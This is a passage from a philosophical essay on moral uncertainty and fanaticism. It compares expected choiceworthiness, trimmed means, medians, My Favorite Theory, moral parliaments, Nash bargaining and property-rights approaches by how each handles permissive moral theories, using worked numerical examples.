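Makins changes the numbers that go into the calculation. Another approach keeps each theory's own scores and changes how the agent combines them, so that a theory she barely believes can't determine the decision. Its supporters mainly want to prevent fanaticism, but it might also protect permissions, since under MEC a demanding theory can eliminate them even if it is barely credible.

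### A formal definition of fanaticism

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) uses the example of a small firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. In the room on the right, a collapsed person will die unless the robot holds back the flames until human firefighters arrive. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are still inside. The robot has time for only one room.

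Its utilitarian theory favors the left room, where it can expect to save two people instead of one. Its deontological theory favors the right room, because the robot has a very strong duty to save anyone it finds in immediate danger. The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology. (Credence here measures how much support a theory has in society.)

| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
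|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC the robot goes right, against a theory that almost everyone it serves accepts. The threshold formula implies that it would go right at any credence in deontology above 1/9,001, or about 0.011 percent.

Szabo and colleagues build their definition of fanaticism in three steps:

- A group of theories is dominant in a decision if those theories alone would rank the acts just as all the theories together do, while the remaining theories alone would rank them differently.
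- A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories the agent starts with and whatever her options, there are further theories with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant if she added them. Here k is a number between 0 and 0.5.
- A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small.

Deontology is dominant in the robot's decision. The demanding theory is also dominant in the $500 case, because both it and MEC rank donating first. The permissive theory ranks the two acts equally. So a theory can be dominant without high stakes.

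Szabo and colleagues don't count every case of dominance as fanaticism. They imagine two equally probable theories that favor opposite acts by the same amount, and a third theory, with a credence of 0.01, that breaks the tie. They rightly find this entirely reasonable. But permitting both acts is different from being deadlocked between them, and MEC treats the two alike if a permissive theory scores the acts equally.

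They prove that MEC is Pascalian by constructing a theory that determines the ranking of acts despite its low credence. Suppose the totals from the agent's existing theories all lie between −10 and 10, so no two acts are more than 20 points apart. She adds a theory with a credence of 0.001 that puts neighboring acts in its ranking 21,000 points apart. Weighted by her credence, that gap is 21 points, which is more than 20, so the new theory determines the whole ranking. If her credence were a thousand times smaller, scores a thousand times larger would have the same effect.

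Maximin, the cautious rule that ranks acts only by their worst scores, is Pascalian too. A new theory determines the ranking if it scores every act lower than any existing theory does, however low its credence.

### Trimmed means and medians

In statistics, a standard way to stop a few extreme values from distorting an average is to discard them. Szabo and colleagues adapt this to moral theories. For each act, the agent sorts the theories by the score they give it, discards the lowest-scoring theories up to a total credence of k, does the same with the highest-scoring ones, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, the robot discards deontology for both rooms. That leaves −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it goes left.

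They prove that this trimmed mean is not fanatical for credences up to the cutoff but is fanatical for any credence above it. The cutoff also determines whether a demanding theory can override a permission. In the $500 case, the woman's credence in the demanding theory is exactly 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.1 removes that theory. Keeping and donating the money then both score 0, and she may do either. If her credence rises to 0.11, the theory is no longer removed, donating scores 1.1, and she has to donate.

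The cutoff therefore determines how much doubt about a permission she may ignore. Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate value but don't say how to choose it.

Their other rule takes trimming to its limit and compares the acts' medians. An act's weighted median is the score with at most half the credence in theories that score the act higher and at most half in theories that score it lower. A theory with more than half the credence therefore always supplies the median, whatever scores the others give, so the median, as they prove, is not fanatical for any k below 0.5.

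Suppose the woman has 0.6 credence in the permissive theory, which scores both acts at 0, and 0.4 in the demanding theory. Both acts have a median score of 0, so both are appropriate, and they would remain so even if the demanding theory's scores were a million times larger. Now suppose she instead gives 0.6 credence to a common-sense theory that forbids theft and scores stealing for charity at −100. She may keep the money or donate it, but she may not steal. She keeps both the permissions of common sense and its ban on theft, which she could not do under MEC.

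But when one theory has more than half of the credence, the median doesn't reflect how much is at stake under the others. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, should split the drug under MEC. If she becomes 51 percent confident that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, the median is 50 for giving everything to the human and 49 for splitting. She must then let the chimpanzee die for a gain of one point, although splitting is better by 48 points on the view she gives 49 percent credence. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way.

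The median also violates Dominance. If Jane is 60 percent sure that animal welfare has no value, the foie gras and the risotto have the same median, so she may order either. If the permissive theory scores its two acts equally, no rule that uses only scores and credences can both allow the woman to keep her $500 and require Jane to order the risotto, because the scores and credences are the same in both cases. To treat the cases differently, the agent needs further information about the permission, such as its justifying strength.

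### Why the median needs a common zero

A more surprising cost appears when no theory has a majority. Suppose an indifferent theory gives acts A and B the same score, L. Two other theories disagree about them:

| | Indifferent theory (0.4) | Second theory (0.3) | Third theory (0.3) | Median if L = 0 | Median if L = 20 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0.4L |
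| B | L | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4L + 3 |

B has the higher median if L is 0, and A has the higher median if L is 20. When L is 0, the indifferent theory's score is the middle of A's three scores, so A's median is 0. When L is 20, that score is the highest of the three, and A's median is 10. B's median is 5 in both cases. MEC recommends B by 3 points whatever L is. A trimmed mean with a cutoff of 0.3 has the same problem as the median, since it also switches from B to A when L goes from 0 to 20.

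So the indifferent theory now affects the choice, but through a number unrelated to how the two acts compare. Szabo and colleagues assume that theories share a zero as well as a unit, so that a theory that scores both acts at 20 differs from one that scores both at 0. This is a stronger assumption than MEC needs, since MEC requires only a common unit, and even that is hard to find. Someone who thinks she may either keep her money or give it away usually has no idea whether both acts are worth 0 or both are worth 20.

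### Following the most probable theory

Under the simple form of My Favorite Theory, which MacAskill and Ord credit to Edward Gracely, an agent may do anything her most probable theory permits. This fully protects that theory's permissions. If the woman gives 0.4 of her credence to the permissive theory and 0.3 to each of two others, she may keep her money or donate it. She doesn't have to translate the permission into scores, so it doesn't matter whether donating is equal to keeping the money, better, or on a par with it.

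Its defenders had to change the rule to deal with ties, and the change removes this advantage. Gustafsson and Torpman's version satisfies Dominance by consulting the agent's second favorite theory when her favorite permits several acts. The agent in the earlier example has 0.9 credence in the permissive theory, 0.08 in egoism and 0.02 in the demanding theory. Egoism is her second favorite, so she has to keep the money, even if the demanding theory's stakes are a million times greater than egoism's. She loses her permission, as she does under MEC, but here the theory with the next-highest credence determines what she must do.

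A tie between theories causes a different problem. MacAskill and Ord describe John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore add that he may not follow the tied theory he violated more recently. The sabotage violates the pro-choice view, so he can't appeal to that view on Thursday.

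They also need a way to count theories, because splitting the theory with the highest credence into two versions can put another theory ahead. They treat two theories as the same only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord object with the case of Tracy, who has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much priority they give to people who are worse off. All 98 forbid what utilitarianism requires in her present choice, but utilitarianism is her favorite theory, so on their view she has to follow it.

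Permissive theories are especially vulnerable to this. Scheffler's prerogative lets people give their own good extra weight, but how much is open to dispute. Someone might be 90 percent sure that she has such a prerogative but divide that credence equally among 90 possible weights. If she had 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and no more than 1 percent in any other theory, she would have to act as if she had no prerogative.

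In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that if the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favorite Theory can use it. He adds that theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact degree of priority, may deserve to be at a disadvantage. The first reply is reasonable, though it doesn't supply the grouping. The second is hard to accept for prerogatives, because uncertainty about where a permission ends isn't much of a reason to doubt that it exists.

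My Favorite Option gets around the counting problem by looking at acts instead of theories. The agent chooses the act that is most likely to be permissible, so Tracy follows the prioritarian majority. This is the same permissibility rule that van de Poel considered for lockdowns, and it still requires the woman to donate her $500. It can also lead an agent in a circle. MacAskill and Ord give the example of Ursula, who is choosing among four options:

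| | Credence | Options from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.33 | A, A′, C, B |
| Theory 2 | 0.33 | C, B, A, A′ |
| Theory 3 | 0.34 | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A. When offered B, she switches because B is better on theories 2 and 3. She then switches to C, which is better than B on theories 1 and 2, and finally to A′, which is better than C on theories 1 and 3. But A′ is worse than A on all three theories, so her trades have left her with an option she is certain is worse than the one she started with.

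### A plan that every theory rejects

Gustafsson once thought that immunity to such trades was an advantage of My Favorite Theory. His 2022 paper rejects the rule because of a similar problem. An agent divides her credence equally between two maximizing theories. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them but not which one, and that reading it will raise her credence in that theory to, say, 60 percent. She will then choose between a bold act and a cautious one, with these scores:

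| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold act, if the argument favors theory 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Bold act, if the argument favors theory 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Cautious act, in either case | 4 | 4 |

The bold act is better on whichever theory the argument favors, so under My Favorite Theory she chooses it. Before she reads the paper, she can calculate what this plan is worth on each theory. If theory 1 is true, she has a 60 percent chance of finding an argument for it, so the bold plan is worth (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4 on theory 1. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on theory 2. The cautious plan is worth 4 on both, so both theories favor it, and she can see this without comparing their units.

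Gustafsson shows that the same objection applies to My Favorite Option and to variance voting. It also applies to the median, which is determined by the theory with 60 percent of her credence. A trimmed mean with a cutoff of 0.1 avoids the objection here because neither theory is improbable enough to discard. But if the argument raises her credence to 90 percent, and the bold act scores −50 on the other theory instead of 1, the trimmed mean favors a plan worth −0.5 on each theory over one worth 4.

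MEC never recommends such a plan as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories throughout. Gustafsson thinks that any exchange rate is probably arbitrary. He still concludes that MEC might be the best approach available, even though he helped develop its main rival. His argument is a good reason not to ignore stakes. It is less relevant to permissions, because both of his theories are maximizing and neither permits more than one act in any of the choices.

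### Bounding the scores

An agent could keep MEC but limit how large a theory's scores can be. In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's example, an agent is 99.9 percent sure that option H is very bad, but MEC requires her to choose it because it scores 1,000,000 on a theory in which she has 0.1 percent credence. If scores must stay between −100 and 100, H's expected choiceworthiness falls from 900.1 to (0.999 × −100) + (0.001 × 100) = −99.8, while G's stays at 10, so she should choose G.

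Bounding choiceworthiness borrows from decision theory, where some philosophers argue that a rational person's utilities must have an upper and a lower limit. MacAskill and colleagues point out that fanaticism also arises when people are unsure of the facts. They expect the best solution to that problem to be the best one for moral uncertainty too, though they think nobody has found a fully satisfactory one.

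Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that bounded scores carry over so easily to moral theories. Some moral theories are unbounded. On a utilitarian view that adds up everyone's welfare, for example, each additional happy person makes the world better by as much as the last. A version whose scores level off would be a different theory, and an agent with any credence in the unbounded version would still be open to fanaticism.

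Baker considers the argument that a moral theory's scores must be bounded because a rational person should be able to adopt them as her own utilities, and rational utilities are bounded. He answers that it seems rational to value each additional happy day of life as much as the one before, without limit. Anyone who thinks this might be right can't rule out unbounded moral theories with that argument.

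The agent might impose the limit herself, whether or not the theories include one. But this can make a theory indifferent between options it originally ranked far apart. Suppose utilitarianism gives one point for each life saved, and she caps its scores at 100. Saving 200 people and saving 300 now both score 100. If she has 1 percent credence in another theory that slightly favors saving the 200, she has to let the other 100 people die. The cap has made utilitarianism indifferent between the two rescues, so the other theory swamps it, as it would a permissive theory. A limit that the scores approach but never reach would preserve some difference between the two rescues, but the larger the numbers of people, the more easily another theory could outweigh that difference. Neither kind of limit helps a permissive theory whose scores were equal to begin with.

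Infinite scores may allow a different solution. MacAskill and Ord's version of Doug's case has two possible exchange rates between utilitarianism and the absolutist theory that forbids lying. On the first, the theories agree about the value of a life, and a lie is infinitely bad on absolutism. On the second, they agree about how bad a lie is, so lives have only infinitesimal value on absolutism, and the ten lives Doug could save matter 99 times as much on utilitarianism as the lie does on absolutism. Doug isn't sure which exchange rate is right, so he should give each some credence. If he has 1 percent credence in absolutism, he should lie as long as he has more than about 0.01 percent credence in utilitarianism with the second exchange rate.

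This gives the right answer, but only because a theory with very low credence and infinite relative stakes outweighs utilitarianism with the first exchange rate, in which Doug has nearly all his credence. The two theories happen to agree here, but they might not in another case.

### The case for tolerating fanaticism

Perhaps fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1 percent. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living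 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless: it recommends giving up any sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid: at some point, no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a very slight decrease in its probability.
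- It is non-transitive: one gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first isn't better than the third.

Their argument applies very closely to the trimmed mean if we read probabilities as credences. With a cutoff of 0.1, the rule is timid because a theory with a credence of 0.1001 counts in full, while one with a credence of 0.0999 can be discarded even if its stakes are a trillion times greater. Szabo and colleagues prove that the rule isn't fanatical below the cutoff, but this comes with a sharp boundary that seems to have no moral significance.

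Bounded value is the most natural explanation of timidity, but it makes choices about the future depend on irrelevant facts, such as how many happy people lived in the distant past. Suppose that a world in which n billion happy people ever live has a value of 100n/(n + 10), which never reaches 100. Someone can either add 1 billion happy people for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of adding 20 billion. If nobody else ever lives, the certain option adds about 9.1 in expected value and the gamble about 6.7, so the certain option is better. If 100 billion happy people have already lived, the certain option adds about 0.08 and the gamble about 0.14, so the gamble is better.

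*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) goes further and argues that we should accept fanaticism. Wilkinson's central example compares saving one life for certain with a lottery that has a tiny chance of creating perhaps trillions of blissful lives. He holds that the lottery is better if its possible outcome is good enough. He argues that people who deny this must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in gambles or let their uncertainty about background facts influence their choices irrationally.

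These are serious drawbacks, but fanaticism has a serious drawback too. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes it as an apparently obvious counterexample to expected value theory, because it recommends acts that almost certainly won't work over acts that certainly will. Beckstead and Thomas also find recklessness implausible, and their proof doesn't show which of the three features is the least bad. But they do show that someone who treats uncertainty about values as expected utility theory requires can't easily stay neutral among them, because if she has any credence in a reckless theory, she has to be reckless herself.

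Even if Wilkinson is right, his argument doesn't justify the way MEC treats permissions. In his cases, an improbable theory determines the choice because an enormous amount would be at stake if it were true. In Hedden's mild egoism case, very little would be at stake even if the theory were true, yet MEC still requires the agent to save her money instead of donating it. Someone could therefore accept every fanatical gamble and still think that a one-in-a-million chance that egoism is true shouldn't take away the agent's permission to donate.

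## Moral parliaments and bargaining between theories

A trimmed mean ignores any theory the agent finds improbable enough. A less drastic approach is to imagine representatives of every theory voting or bargaining over what she does, each with influence in proportion to her credence in their theory. Someone with a little credence in a demanding theory would then make some but not all of the sacrifices it requires.

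### Bostrom's parliament

Nick Bostrom proposed a parliamentary model in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). He doubted that people could simply apply expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, because many moral theories don't require people to always maximize expected utility. In his summary, reprinted in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

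A plain vote would let a theory with 51 percent of the delegates win every time. Bostrom's remedy is to have the delegates believe that an act's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, which gives even a party with a large majority a reason to make deals with small ones. In fact, the act with the most votes always wins, so the agent never leaves a moral decision to chance.

In Bostrom's example, someone has 10 percent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 percent in egoism. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them. She might therefore donate part of her income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly. But egoism isn't a permissive theory. Its delegates want her to keep the money, so they have something to bargain for. Delegates who thought keeping and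 donating the money were equally good would have no reason to resist the utilitarians.

Bostrom admitted that the model was incomplete. He wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had not fully worked out what would count as blackmail, and he had no rule for setting the agenda.

### Following one decision through the parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives a fuller version of the moral parliament. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options, or agree to support a compromise. Newberry and Ord favor proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. But they keep Bostrom's pretense, in which delegates act as if this rule applied while the option with the most votes actually wins.

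In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy a pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She divides her credence among four views, which send 100 delegates.

| View | Delegates | Permitted dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters, but not that of clams | 30 | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Curry |
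| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Without any deals, the pie would get 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 10. The 20 delegates who object only to pork could vote for either of the other dishes. All the delegates except the 40 who would vote for the pie strongly oppose it, and the 10 who speak for all animals strongly oppose the linguine too. Each delegate believes that every vote adds one percentage point to a dish's chances, so those who object to a dish bargain with the others to keep them from voting for it. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think it would probably win, and they expect MEC to favor it too. My Favorite Theory favors the pie, and My Favorite Option favors the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible.

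The curry might not win. The 40 human-welfare delegates like it least, so they would never vote for it to keep out a worse dish. The other 60 could outvote them, but don't know they need to unite behind one dish. They think a vote for linguine hurts the pie's chances as much as a vote for curry. If the 20 anti-pork delegates joined the remaining 10 in voting for curry, and the 30 vertebrate delegates held out for linguine, the pie would win with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others, although 60 delegates thought it was wrong. The pretense gives large parties a reason to compromise, but it also removes a reason for smaller parties to form a coalition.

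Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament finds compromises that MEC misses. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 5 on both. Under MEC, at least one of the first two options beats the third, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. But delegates who believed a lottery would decide the vote wouldn't choose the third option either. With equal credences, they would expect an average score of 5.5 from voting for their favorites. They would agree to an option that scored 6 on both theories, but MEC also selects that option when the theories carry about equal weight.

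The parliament also has difficulty when there is only one decision to make. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* imagines two theories, one slightly more probable than the other. Option A is a tiny bit better than option B on the more probable theory, but vastly worse on the other. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins, just as it does under My Favorite Theory. Another commenter suggested adding dummy bills that nobody would carry out, so that the delegates would always have something to trade, but admitted that this was ugly.

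### Selling votes on a matter of indifference

In the $500 case, the permissive theory has 90 delegates and the demanding theory has 10. Suppose the parliament's only motion is whether to keep or donate the money, and the 90 are indifferent. The demanding theory again determines the outcome, because donating wins by 10 votes to 0 if the 90 abstain and by about 55 to 45 if they each toss a coin.

Unlike a theory that adds zero to a sum, an indifferent delegate can trade her vote for something she cares about. Suppose the parliament is also voting on whether the woman should break a promise to a friend in order to do more good elsewhere. The permissive theory is a form of common-sense morality that forbids this, so its 90 delegates offer to vote for donating the $500 if the other 10 vote for keeping the promise. The 10 accept, and the woman donates the money and keeps her promise.

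The common-sense delegates gained influence in return for their votes, but the woman still isn't free to keep her money. They also made a bad bargain. Because of the pretense, they thought there was a 10 percent chance that the parliament would tell her to break the promise, and they gave up her permission to keep the money in order to remove that risk. In fact, their 90 votes were already enough to prevent it.

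If egoism has 8 delegates and the demanding theory has 2, both groups will seek the other 90 delegates' votes. Whether she keeps or donates the money may then depend on which group can offer more on other issues, and either way the choice is not left to her.

A better solution might be a motion to leave the choice to her, which is possible because Newberry and Ord allow delegates to introduce new options. The 90 permissive delegates could easily pass it, but they would have a reason to do so only if her freedom had value under their theory, as Barry and Tomlin assume. If the two acts were merely equal under their theory, the delegates would be indifferent to this motion too.

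### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with a formula from economics. John Nash's solution to a bargaining problem is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, compared with what they would get if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as the parties and use the agent's credences as exponents. She chooses the option A that maximizes

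N(A) = [C₁(A) − d₁]^P(T₁) × … × [Cₙ(A) − dₙ]^P(Tₙ)

Here dᵢ is the score that theory Tᵢ gives to the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. No theory may do worse than its disagreement score. The options include lotteries over acts. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the result, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. This approach therefore avoids the counting problem that My Favorite Theory faces.

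No fact settles what happens if moral theories fail to agree, as it would for people bargaining over a house, so this "disagreement point" has to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options. One assigns each theory the score of its worst available option. Another is a lottery in which each theory's favorite act has a chance equal to the agent's credence in that theory. A third is doing nothing. They suggest picking whichever gives satisfactory results.

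Suppose the lottery winner can divide her prize between the charity and her family, and the scores change steadily with the share s that goes to the charity. If the worst available scores are the disagreement point, the gains are 990s on the impartial theory and 20(1 − s) on the family theory. She maximizes

N = (990s)^0.4 × [20(1 − s)]^0.6

which is greatest when s is 0.4. So she gives 40 percent to the charity and 60 percent to her family, whereas MEC sends everything to the charity.

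The 990 and the 20 make no difference to this answer. If she multiplies all the impartial theory's scores by k, its gain is k times as large for every option, so every product is k^0.4 times as large and the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the ranking either, because the constant cancels out in the subtraction. She therefore doesn't need to normalize the theories or set an exchange rate between them. The family theory would keep its 60 percent even if the impartial theory's scores were a million times larger, so the impartial theory can't swamp it by having higher stakes.

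Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate a drawback of this protection with someone who has 60 percent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 percent that it is as bad as cannibalism. She would enjoy the meat only slightly more than a vegetarian meal, so avoiding it might well be appropriate. But if these are her only two options and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst score, the Nash solution is for her to eat the meat with 60 percent probability.

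The formula does respond to stakes within each theory when a compromise is available. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.7 on both. The third option is the Nash solution whenever credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. MEC also favors it over that range if the two scales share a unit, but the Nash formula doesn't require that assumption.

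Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so each further gain on a theory counts for less. This favors options that do fairly well on every theory, which seems to explain why many donors want to split their money between causes. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that if the scores rise steadily with spending, the formula ranks an even split equal to a coin toss for the whole sum. They doubt that donors who like to split would be just as happy with the coin toss, and they count this against the bargaining approach.

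### When an improbable theory wins the bargain

The Nash formula resists fanaticism without ruling it out. Suppose T₁ is the probable theory and favors act A, while T₂ is improbable and favors act B. With these two acts and lotteries between them, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that B is the solution if and only if

P(T₂)/P(T₁) > {[C₁(A) − C₁(B)] / [C₁(B) − d₁]} × {[C₂(B) − d₂] / [C₂(B) − C₂(A)]}

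Suppose the agent has 1 percent credence in T₂, so the left side is about 0.0101. On T₁, A is better than B by 1 point, and B is better than the disagreement point by 200. On T₂, B is better than A by 10 points and better than the disagreement point by 11. The right side is (1/200) × (11/10) = 0.0055, which is smaller, so she must do B. T₁'s representative gives way, even though T₁ is far more probable, because a breakdown in the bargaining would be so bad on T₁.

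This can't happen if the disagreement point is the worst available score on each theory, because C₁(B) − d₁ is then zero and a breakdown is no worse than B according to T₁. The risk of fanaticism therefore depends on the choice of disagreement point, which neither moral theory determines. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether the examples that worry people would meet the condition.

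### An indifferent theory in the Nash product

Rescaling protects a theory with small differences, but a theory with no differences is another matter. In the $500 case, suppose the disagreement point is the worst available score on each theory. The permissive theory scores both acts at 0, so its gain is zero whatever the woman does. The products are

- N(donate) = 0^0.9 × 10^0.1 = 0
- N(keep) = 0^0.9 × 0^0.1 = 0

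Taken literally, this is a tie, so she may do either. But by the same reasoning, if she had one-in-a-million credence in a theory on which all acts were equally good, every product would be zero and murder would be as appropriate as anything else. It is more sensible to leave out of the product any theory that ranks her options equally. Donating then scores 10^0.1 and keeping the money scores 0, so the demanding theory determines the choice.

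Changing the disagreement point doesn't help her. If failing to agree meant burning the money, which scored −5 on the permissive theory, both products would include the same factor, 5^0.9, and donating would still have the higher product. The lottery over the theories' favorite acts isn't defined here, because the permissive theory has two favorites. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note this problem in a footnote and set it aside.

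The result also changes abruptly when the permissive theory becomes indifferent. Suppose the woman can donate any part of the $500, and the permissive theory favors keeping the money by a thousandth of a point. The Nash solution is to donate 10 percent, or $50. If that preference disappears, she has to donate all $500.

Her other theories divide the influence that the indifferent theory loses. With 0.9 credence in the permissive theory, 0.08 in egoism and 0.02 in the demanding theory, the remaining exponents are 0.08 and 0.02, so she donates a fifth of the money, or $100. If she moves 0.01 of her credence from egoism to the demanding theory, she donates $150. Her donation changes much less than under MEC, where the same shift took her from keeping everything to giving everything. But the formula still requires an exact amount, although she is 90 percent sure that the amount is up to her.

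### Dividing the budget by credence

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), Harry Lloyd gives theories property instead of votes. Each theory has an imagined agent who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The agents may spend their shares or trade with one another, and the decision-maker carries out the result.

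His first example is a banker with 60 percent credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best recipients and 40 percent in a theory that favors helping future generations. If she has 100 units to give, 60 go to global health and 40 to future generations. MEC would instead send all 100 to global health if each theory counts a unit spent on its own cause as five times as valuable as a unit spent on the other.

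The agents make contracts when both of them can gain. Suppose each owns 50 units, and they can buy three goods:

| | Value per unit on theory 1 | Value per unit on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −10 |
| Y | 9 | 9 |
| Z | −10 | 10 |

If the first agent spends 50 on X and the second spends 50 on Z, their purchases cancel out and the total is 0 on both theories. If they agree to spend everything on Y, the total is 900 on both. They can also make contracts about later decisions. In another of Lloyd's examples, the agents share two budgets, and each cares more about a different one. If each gives up its share of the budget it cares less about, both agents' totals rise from 750 to 1,100.

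Lloyd objects that the Nash formula applies only to theories that treat risky acts as expected utility theory does, and that it penalizes risk-averse theories. If the banker's health theory is sufficiently risk-averse, its representative will accept a poor deal to avoid the chance of getting nothing. In Lloyd's example, the version of the formula that uses a lottery as the disagreement point gives global health only about half the money, even though the banker has 60 percent credence in the health theory. Lloyd instead has each representative rank the deals that are efficient and acceptable to everyone. The solution is the deal whose lowest ranking from any representative is highest.

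Critics can object that ownership by credence ignores real differences in stakes. If an agent moves her credence from a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much, the new version gets only the share of the budget that the old one had. Lloyd replies that choiceworthiness can't be compared across theories. Returning to Hedden's choice between total and average happiness, he argues that changing how much each unit of average happiness counts only moves the implausible verdicts to other cases, so no exchange rate works everywhere. This is good evidence that some theories can't be compared, but it doesn't show that none can.

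He also rejects the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect her luck to even out, which helps justify maximizing expected value. But if a moral theory is false, it is false every time she acts on it, so her luck may not even out.

### Whether a permissive theory may spend its share freely

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a similar account called the Moral Marketplace Theory. Representatives again own shares in proportion to credence, and if they can't agree, each spends its own share. When they can all gain from a deal, the Nash formula selects one. The formula doesn't need credences as exponents, because the shares already reflect them.

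Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate a permissive theory with the case of George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and gets a letter asking him to save a child's life with the money. He is confident in a common-sense theory on which donating is optional, but has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate. Suppose his savings are 100 units and his credence in Singer's view is 10 percent. The Singerian representative donates its 10 units. The common-sense representative is indifferent between donating its 90 and spending them on the car, and Kaczmarek and colleagues count both as appropriate. So George may give away all 100 units, or give 10 and keep 90. They mention only these two possibilities, but the same reasoning seems to allow him to give any amount between 10 and 100.

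This result is attractive because George's freedom to keep his money depends on how confident he is that he has it. If he had 50 percent credence in Singer's view, he would have to give 50 units. He doesn't need an exchange rate or a measure of how strongly common sense justifies keeping the money. The rule also protects permissions that have nothing to do with self-interest. A donor who was 90 percent sure that she could choose any reputable charity would owe only 10 units to the most effective one.

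Dividing the money among theories in proportion to credence also answers Hedden's example of the mild egoist theory. At a credence of one in a million, egoism's share of $500 would be a twentieth of a cent.

The freedom comes from a stipulation that Kaczmarek and colleagues call natural, not from the bargaining theory itself. One of the axioms behind Nash's solution, Pareto optimality, rules out an outcome if another is better for one party and no worse for the rest. Donating all 100 units is better than buying the car on Singer's view and no worse on common sense, so this axiom would require George to donate everything. Nash's formula doesn't settle the matter, because the common-sense representative gains nothing whatever George does. The theory is about parties who can all gain from an agreement, and here only Singer's representative can.

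Dominance also requires George to donate everything if common sense scores the two acts equally, so defenders of his permission have to reject it.

Lloyd's earlier paper doesn't discuss permissive theories, and its rules have conflicting implications for them. Each agent may use its resources as it sees fit, and several acts can be appropriate, which suggests that the agent representing common sense could buy the car. But the rule for choosing between deals considers only Pareto-optimal outcomes, which would leave George with nothing.

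Michael Plant had earlier sketched a looser version, internal bargaining. In this version, someone with 10 percent credence in Singer's view gives away about 10 percent of her resources, or slightly more, since common sense also favors some giving. Plant worried that the stronger party might overpower the weaker one, making the approach resemble My Favorite Theory. He thought this would be rare, because the weaker party could refuse to cooperate later, when the stronger one needed its help.

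### Choices that can't be divided

The bystander's choice about whether to give up her legs can't be divided the way a budget can. For choices like hers, Lloyd gives each theory lottery tickets in proportion to the credence in it, and the winning theory determines the act. The theories' representatives may make contracts with each other before the draw.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flooded quarry that has 10 giraffes trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If the agent blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. The agent gives equal credence to Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

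| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
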